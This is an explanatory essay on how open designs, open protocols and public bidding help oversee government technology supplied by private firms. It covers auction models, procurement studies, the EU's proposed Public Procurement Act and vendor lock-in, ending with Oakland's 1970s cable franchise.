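# Open designs, open protocols and public bidding as ways to oversee public technology built by private firms

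## Public technology from a single private supplier, and three rules for keeping it open

Governments now use computers to count votes, decide welfare claims, pick taxpayers for audit and grant or refuse visas, and they often buy the software from private firms instead of writing it. These purchases are part of public procurement, the buying of goods, works and services by public bodies under legal rules. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) puts the US federal government's purchases from outside contractors at nearly $700 billion a year.

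Often a single vendor builds, runs and maintains the whole system. It holds the source code, the data formats and most of the knowledge of how the parts fit together. If the system rejects someone's benefit claim, she cannot look up why, and the official who answers her complaint may not be able to either. Three rules are meant to keep such systems answerable to the public: publish the design, connect the parts through published protocols, and award the work by open tender. Each rule opens something different, at a different stage of the purchase.

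### From a stated need to a renewed contract

A purchase begins when an agency decides it needs something, such as quicker translations or earlier warning of a flu wave. Officials then turn the need into written requirements. A supplier has no duty to meet a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as a right to see error rates. The agency then finds a supplier through a tender or a direct award. In a tender, it publishes an invitation to bid (a "request for proposals" in the US) with its requirements and the criteria for choosing a winner. In a direct award ("sole-source" in the US), it gives the contract to a chosen firm without competition. According to Polsky and Doty, the usual justification is that only one supplier can provide what the agency wants.

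After the award, the agency and the vendor sign a contract, the vendor delivers, and the agency tests and accepts the result. The longest stage follows, with years of operation, repairs, software updates and contract amendments. When the contract ends, the agency extends it, renews it or holds a new tender.

Sewage monitoring in the United States has gone through most of this cycle in a few years. From early in the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid the company Biobot to test wastewater for the COVID-19 virus. In January 2023, with that contract about to lapse, the Washington State Department of Health (2023) made the case for its own sole-source contract with Biobot. The state laboratory was analysing samples from 15 of the state's 28 participating treatment plants, and Biobot was analysing those from the other 13. The department wrote that it needed the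 existing CDC contractor so that sampling would stay continuous and standardized. This argument is reasonable, but almost any incumbent can make it, because no other company can promise continuity with the incumbent's own work.

Later that year the CDC chose a different firm, Verily, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Biobot protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears complaints from losing bidders, and the handover stopped while the protest was open. Verily's deal was considerably cheaper, and a wastewater official in Alaska worried about a break in the data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Detecting COVID-19 gets murkier ahead of winter months*. GAO's docket entry *Biobot Analytics, Inc* (2023) lists a Biobot protest over a CDC solicitation as dismissed. By June 2026 Verily's contract was running out. The CDC planned to extend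 it to 14 September to allow time for a new competition, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). Verily won the renewal, Pennic reported that October in *Verily Health Awarded CDC Contract for National Wastewater Surveillance System* (2026).

The CDC changed supplier once and kept its supplier once. Neither outcome shows whether the competition was good. An incumbent can win because it made the best offer or because no rival could have taken over in time.

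### Why one firm ends up with everything

Part of the explanation is that few firms can bid. Sinha (2025) argues in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* that large data systems are hard to build and that only a handful of vendors meet tightly drawn requests for proposals. He notes that a private partner can pay the upfront costs and recover them over the life of the contract, which suits an agency with a tight annual budget and favours firms big enough to wait for their money. The firm that finances the system may well design and operate it too. Where officials lack the expertise to question what the firm proposes, Sinha says, the vendor begins to set the agenda. His main example is digital identity systems, for which he names a small group of suppliers. He does not count bids, so the essay does not show how common the problem is.

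A single contract is also easier to manage. If three firms supply three parts, someone in the agency has to specify how the parts connect and decide who is at fault when a connection fails. Singh and Warso (2026), in *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty*, add that complicated and inconsistent tender procedures favour large incumbents, which can absorb the cost of bidding. They also find that European authorities still choose mainly on price, although the law allows other criteria, because the authorities are short of staff and fear that losing bidders will challenge decisions based on criteria that are harder to measure. Singh and Warso work for a think tank that campaigns for open technology, and their remedies reflect that. Their diagnosis is less partisan, since the staff shortage would also hamper their own proposals.

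American states save effort through cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that others can adopt. One vendor's terms can then spread across many governments. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed more than a thousand AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, transparency 5.3%, and fairness and accountability 2.4%. Counting clauses is a crude measure, because one strong clause can matter more than fifty weak ones, but these shares are low for contracts that in some cases last a decade or more. Kim and Kesari also point out that states acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts and the vendor adds AI features to a product already in use. An agency can therefore acquire an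 AI system without ever holding a competition for one. By the time of renewal, lock-in, the buyer's dependence on a supplier it cannot leave cheaply or quickly, may also have left fewer rivals to compete.

### The three rules and when they act

An open design is source code, hardware plans or model files that the owner publishes under a licence letting anyone study, use, change and share them. Code that outsiders may read but may not freely use, change or share is only source-available. The rule first applies at delivery, when there is something to publish, and continues to apply throughout maintenance, because every update makes the last published version slightly out of date.

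An open protocol is a published set of rules for exchanging data between systems, which any firm may implement and no single firm controls. For example, people who use different companies' email programs can write to each other because the programs follow the same public rules. An agency has to specify the protocol before the vendor builds anything, and gets most of the benefit years later, when it wants to replace one part and keep the rest.

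The open tender rule applies when a contract is awarded and again when it is renewed. It covers the stages in between only if the agency also practises open contracting, which means publishing the records of a purchase's planning, tender, award, contract and later changes.

All three depend on what officials write down before any firm bids. Singh and Warso list terms that a tender can include: full access to the source code, with the practical ability to maintain it without the original supplier; export of data in standard formats; and a demonstration, during the bidding, that the firm can transfer the system to a competitor. They also warn that many public bodies lack the technical and legal staff to check afterwards whether the supplier has kept its promises.

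### Seeing, checking, answering and controlling

Transparency, auditability, accountability and control are different things, though people use the words as if they meant the same. Transparency means that outsiders can see information about a system. Auditability means that someone can test a claim about the system against evidence, which takes logs, records or test access as well as documents. Accountability, as the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it, is a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question it and pass judgment, and the first party may face consequences. Control is the power to change the system or switch it off. A system can easily have one of these without another. A city can publish all of a program's code but keep no record of the program's decisions, so the program is transparent but nobody can audit it. A parliamentary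 committee can summon and question a vendor's director but still have no power to change the software.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. It is insufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code. With machine learning, the code may reveal little because it contains the method of learning, not the rule learned from data. Where chance plays a part, as in a visa lottery, an official could rerun the draw until he liked the result, and the code would look the same. Publication is often unnecessary, it argues, because cryptography offers other kinds of proof. An agency can make a "commitment", the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which fixes its decision rule in advance and lets others verify later that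 nobody swapped it.

The legal scholar Pauline Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that such tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code. Her objection applies equally to published code. A reviewer who reads a flawless program for ranking job applicants will learn little about how earlier employers treated the people in its data, so somebody has to examine the program's results as well.

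Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the broader assumption that someone who can see a system can therefore understand and govern it. They set out ten limits of transparency. One that matters especially for public purchasing is that disclosure can be disconnected from power. If people learn of a wrong and it continues anyway, they may become more cynical. Another is that an organisation can disclose so much that the important page is hard to find. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions that operate a system as well as its code. For a government purchase, that means reading the contract and talking to the caseworkers. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how often transparency fails in these ways.

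Oversight also depends on who is doing it. The buying agency has a contract, a budget and regular meetings with the vendor. The public mostly acts indirectly, as Kroll and colleagues note, by voting and, for those with a suitable grievance, by suing. Sometimes even the agency can't get the information it needs. Polsky and Doty describe a translation software vendor that refused to give its accuracy figure to an agency comparing bids, calling the figure proprietary. Officials who chose a system and defended its cost also have little reason to look for its failures, and agencies sometimes side with the vendor against disclosure. In Spain's BOSCO case, the government itself resisted releasing the code of a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills.

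Confidential access for the agency therefore helps the public only if the agency passes on what it finds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* makes a similar point about technical audits and expert review. It argues that these are essential but cannot replace transparency law, because they leave out the democratic participation behind the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Public oversight, then, means that people outside both the vendor and the buying agency can find out what a system does and have its faults corrected.

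### Five conditions

The case for openness is that publication leads to oversight of that kind. It does so under five conditions:

- *Access*: someone publishes usable material, such as code that compiles or a contract with its annexes.
- *Inspection*: competent outsiders examine it.
- *Match*: what the vendor published is what runs.
- *Response*: the findings force a correction.
- *Exit*: the public, acting through its government, can replace the vendor.

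When all five hold, an outsider reads the published material, finds a fault that the working system really has, and gets either a repair or a new supplier. Without inspection, the material sits unread. The article *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Without match, the outsider may find a fault in a program that nobody uses, or pass a program as sound while a different one makes the decisions. Kroll and colleagues note that a person picked out for a tax audit or a search can know the rule and still wonder whether anyone applied it in her case. They add that systems which keep learning can make a disclosure obsolete as soon as it appears. If neither response nor exit is available, the outsider knows about the fault but cannot act on it.

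Response and exit correspond roughly to a distinction that the economist Albert Hirschman drew in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm or a state can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman thought that economists paid too much attention to leaving and political scientists too much to complaining, and that each affects the other. Complaints are more effective when people could leave, but if leaving is very easy, people may not bother to complain. With public technology, a claimant can complain but cannot switch to another benefits office. Only the agency can drop the vendor, so her complaint has to persuade the agency before it can put pressure on the firm.

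For this reason, response and exit can partly substitute for each other. The public can tolerate a vendor it cannot replace if a court can order repairs, and a vendor's refusal to make repairs matters less if replacing it is cheap. But replacement takes months or years and does nothing for people the old system wrongly turned down, while a repair fixes one fault and leaves the firm responsible for it in place.

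Access has partial substitutes too. A court can appoint a technical expert, or an agency can let in an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, to inspect unpublished material. The public then has to trust the court's or agency's choice of examiner. Match is less of a worry when a tester works on the live system from outside, feeding in cases and recording the answers, because the program under test is the program in use. But Kroll and colleagues rank such black-box testing as the least powerful way to understand software, and the result holds only for the version that was running that day. Inspection has no substitute, because every route to oversight needs a competent person to look.

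Some invented numbers show how much the substitutions matter. Suppose each of the five conditions holds with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. All five then hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If either response or exit is enough, that pair fails only when both fail, so it holds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the whole chain holds with probability 0.8³ × 0.96, or about 0.49. The real conditions are not independent (an agency that fights publication will probably fight correction as well), and nobody has measured the 0.8. But a plan can have no better than an even chance of working even when every step looks fairly safe.

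### A network of sewage sensors

In an invented but plausible example, a health ministry buys an outbreak warning system from one firm. The firm installs sensors at sewage works to measure traces of viruses in the water, and supplies an AI model that turns the readings into a weekly warning level for each district. Hospitals plan their staffing around these levels. CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) already tracks influenza A, COVID-19 and RSV (a common lung infection) in American sewage.

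One winter the system gives no warning for a district of small towns, and the local hospital fills with flu patients. A doctor there wants to know why. A sensor may have clogged, the firm may have trained the model on readings from large cities, or it may have raised the alarm threshold in a software update after complaints about false alarms.

Suppose first that the ministry followed only the tender rule, but also published its contract records. The doctor could learn who bid, what the ministry paid and what it asked for. If the requirements set no limit on missed outbreaks, or called for acceptance tests only in cities, she would have found a cause that reading the code would not reveal. She would learn nothing about the clogged sensor, and she would hear of the new threshold only if the firm had introduced it through a formal contract amendment, which firms seldom do for a routine update.

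If only the protocol is open, she can read how a sensor reports a measurement, including the units, the time stamp and the code for a failed sample. She can't read the messages themselves unless the ministry releases them. If it does, she can spot a sensor that sent nothing for three weeks, and a university can run the same readings through its own model to see whether that model would have raised the alarm. The firm's model stays closed, but the ministry could connect a competitor's model to the sensors it already has.

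An open design alone would let specialists study the sensor plans, the software and the model's numerical parameters. They might discover that the software records every reading below the detection limit as zero, so that small towns look healthy until an outbreak is well under way. A bias the model learned from city data would be much harder to find, and without the readings from that winter nobody could rerun the week in question. The doctor would also have no proof that the ministry's computers were running the published version. If the firm had raised the threshold in an unpublished update, she would see the old threshold in the files and look for a broken sensor.

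Even together, the three rules would give her only access and some prospect of leaving the supplier. She would still have to find her own inspector and her own evidence that the installed system matched the published design. None of the rules would require the firm to correct the threshold once she had found the error. For that, the ministry would have had to include a duty to repair, with a deadline and a penalty, in the contract it signed before installation began.

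## Public bidding: what open competition and published contracts achieve

The health ministry in the sewage example can put a duty to repair into its contract only if some firm will sign it. If four firms want the work, the ministry can insist on the clause, but a sole bidder can refuse it, and the ministry must then give in or go without a system. Much of what people hope for from public bidding depends on this bargaining power. The rest depends on the tender's records, which outsiders can read if the agency publishes them.

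### Four ways to choose a supplier

In an open procedure, any firm may send in a full bid. In a restricted procedure, any firm may apply, but only those that officials shortlist may bid. In a negotiated procedure, officials discuss the offers with the bidders, who can improve them before the final round. Direct awards involve no bidding, and EU law allows them only in narrow cases, such as extreme urgency or work that only one firm can do for technical reasons.

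EU procurement rules apply only to contracts above certain values. Public authorities in the EU spend more than €2.6 trillion a year, and €600 billion of that falls under these rules, according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks views on the revision of the public procurement directives* (2025). National rules alone govern the other three-quarters or so.

### What one more bidder is worth

A standard model of an auction shows why the number of bidders matters. Suppose n firms could build a system. Each firm knows its own cost, and the costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 10 and 20 million. The price starts at the buyer's ceiling of 20 million and drops, and each firm leaves when the price reaches its cost. The auction ends when one firm is left, so the firm with the lowest cost wins and the buyer pays the second-lowest cost.

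On average, n random points divide the range from 10 to 20 into n + 1 equal gaps, each 10/(n + 1) wide. The lowest cost is one gap above 10 and the second-lowest is two gaps above 10, so the expected price is 10 + 20/(n + 1) million.

| Bidders | Expected lowest cost (millions) | Expected price (millions) | Winner's expected margin (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 20.0 (the ceiling) | 5.0 |
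| 2 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 0.9 |

A firm that knows it is the only bidder will bid the buyer's ceiling price. If the official had set the ceiling at 30 million, the firm would have bid 30 million. In the table, a second bidder saves the buyer 3.3 million, and a third saves another 1.7 million. Going from five bidders to ten saves only 1.5 million.

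Sealed bids lead to the same average price. If a firm has a cost of 12 million and one rival that reasons the same way, its best bid is 16 million. With four such rivals, its best bid is 13.6 million, because each extra rival makes a padded bid more likely to lose.

The model assumes that firms do not collude, that bidding costs them nothing, that they do not mind risk, and that one firm's cost has no bearing on another's. If every bidder has to guess how hard it will be to clean up the same messy old database, the winner may be the firm that guessed too low. The model also assumes that the buyer can describe exactly what it wants and will receive it, which is reasonable for printer paper but much less so for a benefits system.

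The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported in 2023 that the average number of bidders per procedure in Europe fell from 5.7 in 2011 to 3.2 in 2021. Over the same decade, the share of procedures with a single bidder rose from 23.5% to 41.8%. In the model, a similar drop from six bidders to three raises the price from 12.9 million to 15 million. In September 2026, the European Commission gave the rise in single-bid procedures as one of its reasons for proposing new rules.

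Single bids do cost more, though by less than the model predicts. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that campaigns for governments to publish their contracts, puts the difference at just over 7%, compared with the table's 20% gap between one bidder and two. A likely reason is that a lone bidder often doesn't know it is alone and bids as if it had competition. The organisation also cites an analysis of 3.5 million European contracts in which tenders with more published information were less likely to attract only one bid.

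### Publishing the invitation

An official who calls a purchase transparent may mean that the agency published the invitation to bid, the signed contract, or later amendments, payments and performance records. Open contracting covers all of these. The invitation lets firms know the work exists and lets everyone else see what the agency asked for. The contract shows the price and the vendor's promises. Without the later records, outsiders cannot tell what the agency finally paid or whether the system worked.

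The best evidence on public bidding concerns the invitation to bid, because governments often require advertising only for contracts above a set value. Contracts just above and just below that threshold are otherwise much alike, so a jump in results there probably comes from the advertising. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

In *Publicity requirements in public procurement*, Coviello and Mariniello (2014) compared a large set of Italian public works contracts above and below a value threshold. Above it, the buyer had to advertise the auction in the regional gazette and two provincial newspapers. Advertising brought in more firms, and the winners offered larger discounts. The winners were also more often large or from outside the region, and these companies tended to keep winning and gain market share. The study found no sign that advertising led to more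 late deliveries or more subcontracting.

American defence purchases turned out differently. US agencies must post contracts they expect to exceed $25,000 on a central website. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2022) compared Defense Department contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. Posting a contract raised the number of bids by about 60% and cut the price by 6%. But cost overruns became 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely, mostly in service contracts and in purchases the economists had classed as complex beforehand. In their model of the market, firms that bid only when they see a public notice are much more prone to overruns than the firms officials would have invited anyway.

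Both studies found more bidders and lower prices, but they disagree about delivery, possibly because the governments were buying different things. Engineers can draw a road in detail before anyone bids, while a service contract leaves more to settle after work begins. The American contracts are also tiny compared with one for a benefits system, although they are typical of the department's contracts, which have a median value of $19,800. Officials almost always gave them to the bidder with the lowest acceptable quote. In larger purchases, agencies can consider past performance, which may screen out some of the firms that caused the overruns.

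A third study examined what happened when notices that were already public became easier to use. The EU had long published procurement notices on its website. In July 2015 it began to offer them as one bulk download in a simple table format, according to Sanchez-Graells in *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*. Duguay, Rauter and Samuels (2023), in *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement*, compared contracts above and below the EU's size thresholds, before and after the release. Afterwards, officials were more likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding. Duguay and his co-authors attribute this to closer scrutiny by campaigners and investigative journalists, and to national regulators who learned from the data.

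Those contracts were also more likely to need costly modifications later. Duguay and colleagues explain this by saying that open bidding stops officials from acting on what they privately know about suppliers. An official who remembers that a firm botched its last project may be unable to take that into account in a formal scoring process.

The abstract of the 2019 version, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Can open data improve procurement outcomes?* (2020), also reports that prices fell and that delays and renegotiations increased most for new vendors, complex projects and contracts awarded on price alone. Opendatasoft, which sells data-publishing software, gives figures that seem to come from that version: 12% more bids, 8% lower prices and a 2.9-percentage-point rise in delays or price increases.

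Giving officials more choice does not necessarily make results worse. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo studied another Italian threshold, below which buyers could more easily hold a restricted auction and leave some firms off the invitation list. Below the threshold, the same firm won repeatedly more often, but the works turned out no worse and may have turned out better. A repeat winner could be a reliable builder or a firm favoured for its personal connections. To tell which, an outsider needs to know how the firm's earlier jobs turned out, which the invitation does not show.

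### Publishing the contract and what happens next

Since 1 January 2011, Slovakia has required public bodies to publish their contracts online, and a contract takes effect only once it is published. Campaigners used the records to show that hospitals had bought scanners at double the normal price from a shell company with ties to a senior politician. Almost 8% of the public looks at a contract or receipt online at least once a year, according to the Open Contracting Partnership, and the scheme cost less than $1 million to set up.

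It is harder to say whether publication improved Slovak purchasing as a whole. *Measuring the benefits of open contracting* (2021), a study by the Dutch development organisation Hivos, compared purchases before and after reforms in Mexico, Paraguay and Slovakia. In Slovakia the share of contracts with one bidder fell by 19 percentage points, and the average contract received two more bids. But interviewees attributed part of the change to new staff, many other regulations and a general shift in how officials did business. In one of the other countries, competition fell slightly. Across the three countries, Hivos found no substantial, statistically significant effect.

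These results are compatible, because exposing a single fraud can justify a cheap register even if the average purchase hardly changes. The Hivos researchers also expected publication to help only where somebody wanted the information and could act on it, and Slovakia had campaigners and journalists ready to do so.

Ukraine's Prozorro system tries to put every stage in one place. Officials, businesses and campaigners began building it in 2014 in response to corruption. Bidders can lower their prices over several rounds of an online auction, and anyone can look up the bids afterwards. Prozorro's software is open source. According to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, the public can use 49 dashboards to examine prices, buyers and warning signs. More than 30,000 people a year use the analytics tools, which in 2023 covered purchases worth about €21 billion. The OECD credits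 policy changes resulting from this analysis with saving €250 million since 2021.

Those figures come from Prozorro itself. They show heavy use, which is some evidence of success, since many open-data portals have few visitors. They do not show what Ukraine would have paid without the system. The savings are measured against officials' own price estimates, so they look larger when those estimates are too high. A study like the Italian and American ones would need, for comparison, similar purchases made outside Prozorro at the same time.

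Governments can also use procurement data to check on themselves. Brazil's Comptroller General runs a program called Alice that searches notices, bids and contracts for signs of fraud or error, though a person still has to follow up on the cases it flags. The OECD reports that Alice screened nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and led to 203 audits, and that the average audit now takes eight days, down from 400.

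Published records are weakest on changes made after a contract is signed. *Public procurement* (2021), from British Politics and Policy at LSE, counted the contract modifications that EU countries reported to the central database between January 2016 and May 2021. Some countries reported hardly any, probably because they were not passing the information on, according to the article. This gap is serious for technology contracts because vendors often build much of the final system under amendments.

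### Why complex technology is harder to put out to bid

A low bid can lead to a high final price. Suppose a firm needs 15 million, including its profit, to build a benefits system. It notices that the agency's specification omits a link to the tax office, and bids 13 million. The agency discovers the omission once work is under way. No other firm can easily add the link, so the vendor charges 4 million for work that costs it 1 million. The agency pays 17 million in total, but the award notice still lists the price as 13 million.

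Private builders face the same difficulty, though they don't have to hold auctions. In *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement*, Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009) examined private building contracts in northern California from 1995 to 2000 and concluded that auctions work poorly when a project is complex, the design is incomplete and few firms are available to bid. Auctions also give a contractor little reason to mention a flaw in the plans before the award, because its rivals would benefit and it would lose the chance to charge for the correction. In a negotiation, the buyer can use the contractor's knowledge before construction starts.

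This evidence is about buildings, and the problem is probably worse with software. Parliament may change the benefit rules halfway through the project, or caseworkers may find that the new screens don't suit the way they work. The agency pays for the resulting changes through contract amendments. Carril and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their American contracts, calculating that the Defense Department would save 2%, or $104 million a year, if it advertised every purchase of simple, fully specified goods and relatively few purchases of complex ones.

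Letting officials decide when to advertise is a drawback for public oversight, though, because a buyer who keeps a notice off the website may be avoiding an unreliable bidder or protecting a favourite. Carril and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also found that buyers preferred incumbent suppliers even after taking prices and overruns into account.

Favouritism can also survive a fully public tender, because officials can write the specification to fit one firm. They might require ten years' experience with a particular product, or an annual turnover that only the incumbent reaches. They might bundle the software with the data centre, so small firms cannot offer the whole package, or leave rivals only two weeks to prepare a bid. The Open Contracting Partnership cites a survey in which 57% of companies said tailor-made specifications were widespread.

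Sometimes a specification favors one supplier without anyone intending it. An official who has used one system for fifteen years will tend to describe that system when asked what the agency needs. Consulting suppliers beforehand helps only if the official talks to several of them, since a single helpful vendor may supply the wording.

When an agency publishes an invitation to bid, outsiders can at least see whether the wording is tailored to a particular firm. A Hungarian study described by the OECD used machine learning to look for such wording in 119,000 government tenders from 2011 to 2020. Adding the text of the tenders raised the accuracy of the predictions from 77% to 82%. The gain is modest, and a statistical flag isn't proof of wrongdoing. A rival firm that recognises a competitor's product in the requirements may be a better detector, if it is willing to complain about an agency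 it hopes to sell to.

A fairly written tender may still fail for lack of suppliers, as happened when Travis County in Texas sought bids for an open-source voting system. A good competition for the first contract also does not stop the agency from renewing it later without another.

### The EU's proposed Public Procurement Act

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the EU's three procurement directives with a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to its announcement, *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*, the regulation would cut the number of procedures from five to three and save €650 million a year in administrative costs. The law firm Loyens & Loeff describes an open procedure, in which any firm can take part from the outset; a dynamic procedure, in which firms join a standing pool and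 compete for repeat purchases; and an innovation procedure, in which the agency states a problem without prescribing the solution, tests what firms come up with and buys what works.

Officials could negotiate in all three. This partly answers the objection that auctions prevent useful conversation, but it also gives officials more room to favour particular bidders. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* proposes to address this with better data. A digital marketplace would link national purchasing platforms and collect records from planning to the end of the contract.

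The proposal would also make price matter less. Under present rules, buyers award more than 60% of public contracts to the cheapest offer, according to *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026) by ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards. Under the proposal, quality would normally count for at least 30% of the score, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts. An agency could still choose on price alone if it explained how the specification would ensure quality. Officials would choose the quality criteria, so an agency buying a benefits system could give points for low error rates and published source code, or for a pleasant interface.

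Other provisions deal with the tricks described above. Buyers could not require bidders to have a turnover of more than half the contract's value, and could require previous public-sector work only if the contract's complexity justified it. This would give a new entrant with good software but few government customers a better chance.

The rules on later changes are less reassuring. According to Loyens & Loeff, a change worth up to 15% of the original contract would need no new procedure, and agencies would have to publish changes above 50% beforehand. Today's general limit for small changes to goods and services contracts is 10%. On a €20 million contract, the new limit would let an agency spend another €3 million with the same vendor, enough to add an AI model that was not in the tender.

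The Open Contracting Partnership's *A digital backbone for EU’s procurement vision* responded in August to a leaked draft of the proposal. The group welcomed the plan for compulsory national and EU data systems, which the final proposal retains. The draft would have covered contracts from €10,000, below the €30,000 threshold the group had suggested. The group worried that governments would fill the new databases and then ignore them. It pointed to eForms, the EU's current standard for procurement notices, where most countries did only enough to comply. Few of them use their own data, and in most member states it is still hard to find out who bought what from whom.

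The group also noticed that the draft budget covered the Commission's costs but set aside nothing for the national systems that would do most of the work. This is a strong practical objection, because officials would gain more freedom to negotiate as soon as the law applied, but the data meant to hold them accountable would depend on 27 governments funding those systems.

In *Public Procurement Act* (2026), published on 29 October, the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for free software (code published as an open design), notes that the proposal recognises free software as a way to pursue innovation, but not as a way to make public services more resilient. FSFE wants the rights granted by free licences to guide all public software purchases, including those of established products. It also argues that choosing a European supplier does not by itself give a public body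 control. FSFE has an interest in the outcome, but its reading points to a real limit of the proposal. The public could learn from a database of contracts which firm supplies a tax system, but a researcher would still need the firm's permission to read the code.

Under the innovation procedure, firms would generally keep the intellectual property in what they develop, with exceptions for overriding public interest. A firm can own its code and still publish it under a free licence, but the agency would have to ask for that licence in the tender, because the procedure itself would not determine who may use the results.

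None of this is law yet. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, according to the European Parliament's progress page, *Public Procurement Act* (2026), and the rules would apply two years after they enter into force. Agencies will probably keep buying software under the current rules for several more years.

### What a tender tells the public about the system

The Slovak records showed the price of the hospital scanners and who was behind the seller, but they could not have shown whether the scanners produced clear images. Most tender documents have the same limit, because they describe the system as the agency imagined it, before anyone built it or changed it to suit the caseworkers.

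With a published contract, someone refused a benefit can still check whether the agency ever asked for an explanation of each decision, just as the doctor can look for a limit on missed outbreaks. The absence of such a requirement is one of the few facts about a closed system that an outsider can establish with certainty.

An agency can use a tender to require bidders to disclose how their systems work and to meet other standards. Chile's central purchasing body has standard bidding documents for AI projects, with requirements on transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and explainability. The OECD argues that a buyer should obtain enough information about how an AI system works, and about its training data, to maintain and monitor the system independently. The public may still see none of this information, because firms commonly mark the technical parts of their bids as confidential.

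A competitive test would reveal more than a written promise. The health ministry could give every bidder the same sewage readings from past winters, score each model on the outbreaks it missed, and publish the test and the scores. The losing firms would have the skill and motive to check the ministry's scoring. If the data included small towns, doctors there could see how each model performed on places like theirs. However, the scores would apply only to the models tested, and the winner might replace its model in the first software update.

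## Lock-in: why competition weakens once the contract is signed

An agency that dislikes what its vendor does after the award can complain, or it can wait for the contract to end and hold another tender. By then the incumbent has a working system and people who understand it, which gives it an advantage over rivals that have only proposals. Economists debated the importance of this advantage half a century ago, when cable television was new.

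### Bidding for a monopoly

In some industries one firm can serve a whole city more cheaply than two, because a second firm would have to lay a second set of pipes or cables. The usual remedy for such a "natural monopoly" was a regulator who set its prices. Harold Demsetz argued in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) that a city with room for only one supplier can still have many bidders. If they don't collude, and the city picks the firm that promises customers the lowest price, that price should be close to cost. Selling the contract to whoever pays the city most would not work, because the winner would charge monopoly prices. Before Demsetz, the Victorian reformer Edwin Chadwick wanted companies to compete for London's entire water supply by naming a price per house, as Crocker and Masten (1996) recall in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*.

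Demsetz's example was a yearly contract to make car licence plates. To keep it simple, he left out durable equipment and uncertainty about the future, though he thought bidding could work with both. He argued that an outgoing firm could sell its network to its successor, and that businesses routinely sign long contracts without a regulator. Richard Posner then proposed short cable franchises. When a franchise ended, the new winner could buy the old firm's plant at its original cost less depreciation.

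Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that the complications Demsetz had set aside were central. No contract can list everything that might happen over fifteen years. When something unforeseen comes up, the agency and the firm have to renegotiate, and each will present the figures that suit it. The agency could threaten to dismiss the firm, but dismissal would mean lawsuits, interrupted service and an admission that it had chosen badly, so it usually compromises.

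The winner also gains advantages that its rivals lack. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985), which develops the argument more fully, counts among these equipment built for one customer and the skills of people who have learned its quirks. Posner's rule for selling the equipment invites a dispute over what it originally cost, especially if the firm bought it from a sister company at an inflated price. Skills are even harder to transfer, because employees have informal understandings with their bosses about promotion and job security and will not readily trust a new employer to honour them. A contest among many firms therefore turns into a negotiation with one, which Williamson calls the "fundamental transformation".

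One objection is that if each bidder expects to make an extra 12 million at renewal, each will cut its first bid by up to 12 million, and the buyer will lose nothing overall. Williamson answered that prices would then be too low at first and too high later, and that bidding below cost is risky when the agency may change the terms before the firm recovers its money. Even if the total price is fair, public oversight suffers because the agency may be unable to replace a firm that refuses to correct a fault.

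### Oakland's cable franchise

Williamson's test case was Oakland, California. In 1970 the city invited five firms to name a monthly fee for a basic service, which consisted mainly of the local channels with better reception. It left the content and price of a second, extended service for later. Focus Cable, a local company, bid $1.70. The next-lowest bid was $3.48, and TelePrompTer, a big national operator, bid $5.95. Focus had just lost its main backer, but two weeks later TelePrompTer offered to finance it in return for control, and the city accepted.

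In March 1971 Focus asked for $4.45 a month for the extended service, and the city approved the price the next day. More than nine in ten subscribers took both services and paid $6.15 a month, of which competition had set only $1.70.

Focus was supposed to finish the network by December 1973, but the following April it was little more than half built. On paper, Oakland could end the franchise, buy the system, or fine Focus $750 for each day of delay. City staff considered holding the company to its contract, but they expected endless work policing a "recalcitrant operator" and doubted that another firm would offer more. The city settled for a fine of $36,000, at most a twentieth of what the contract called for. It also gave Focus more time, let it switch on one cable instead of two, and raised the basic monthly charge for an extra television outlet from 34 cents to $1.70.

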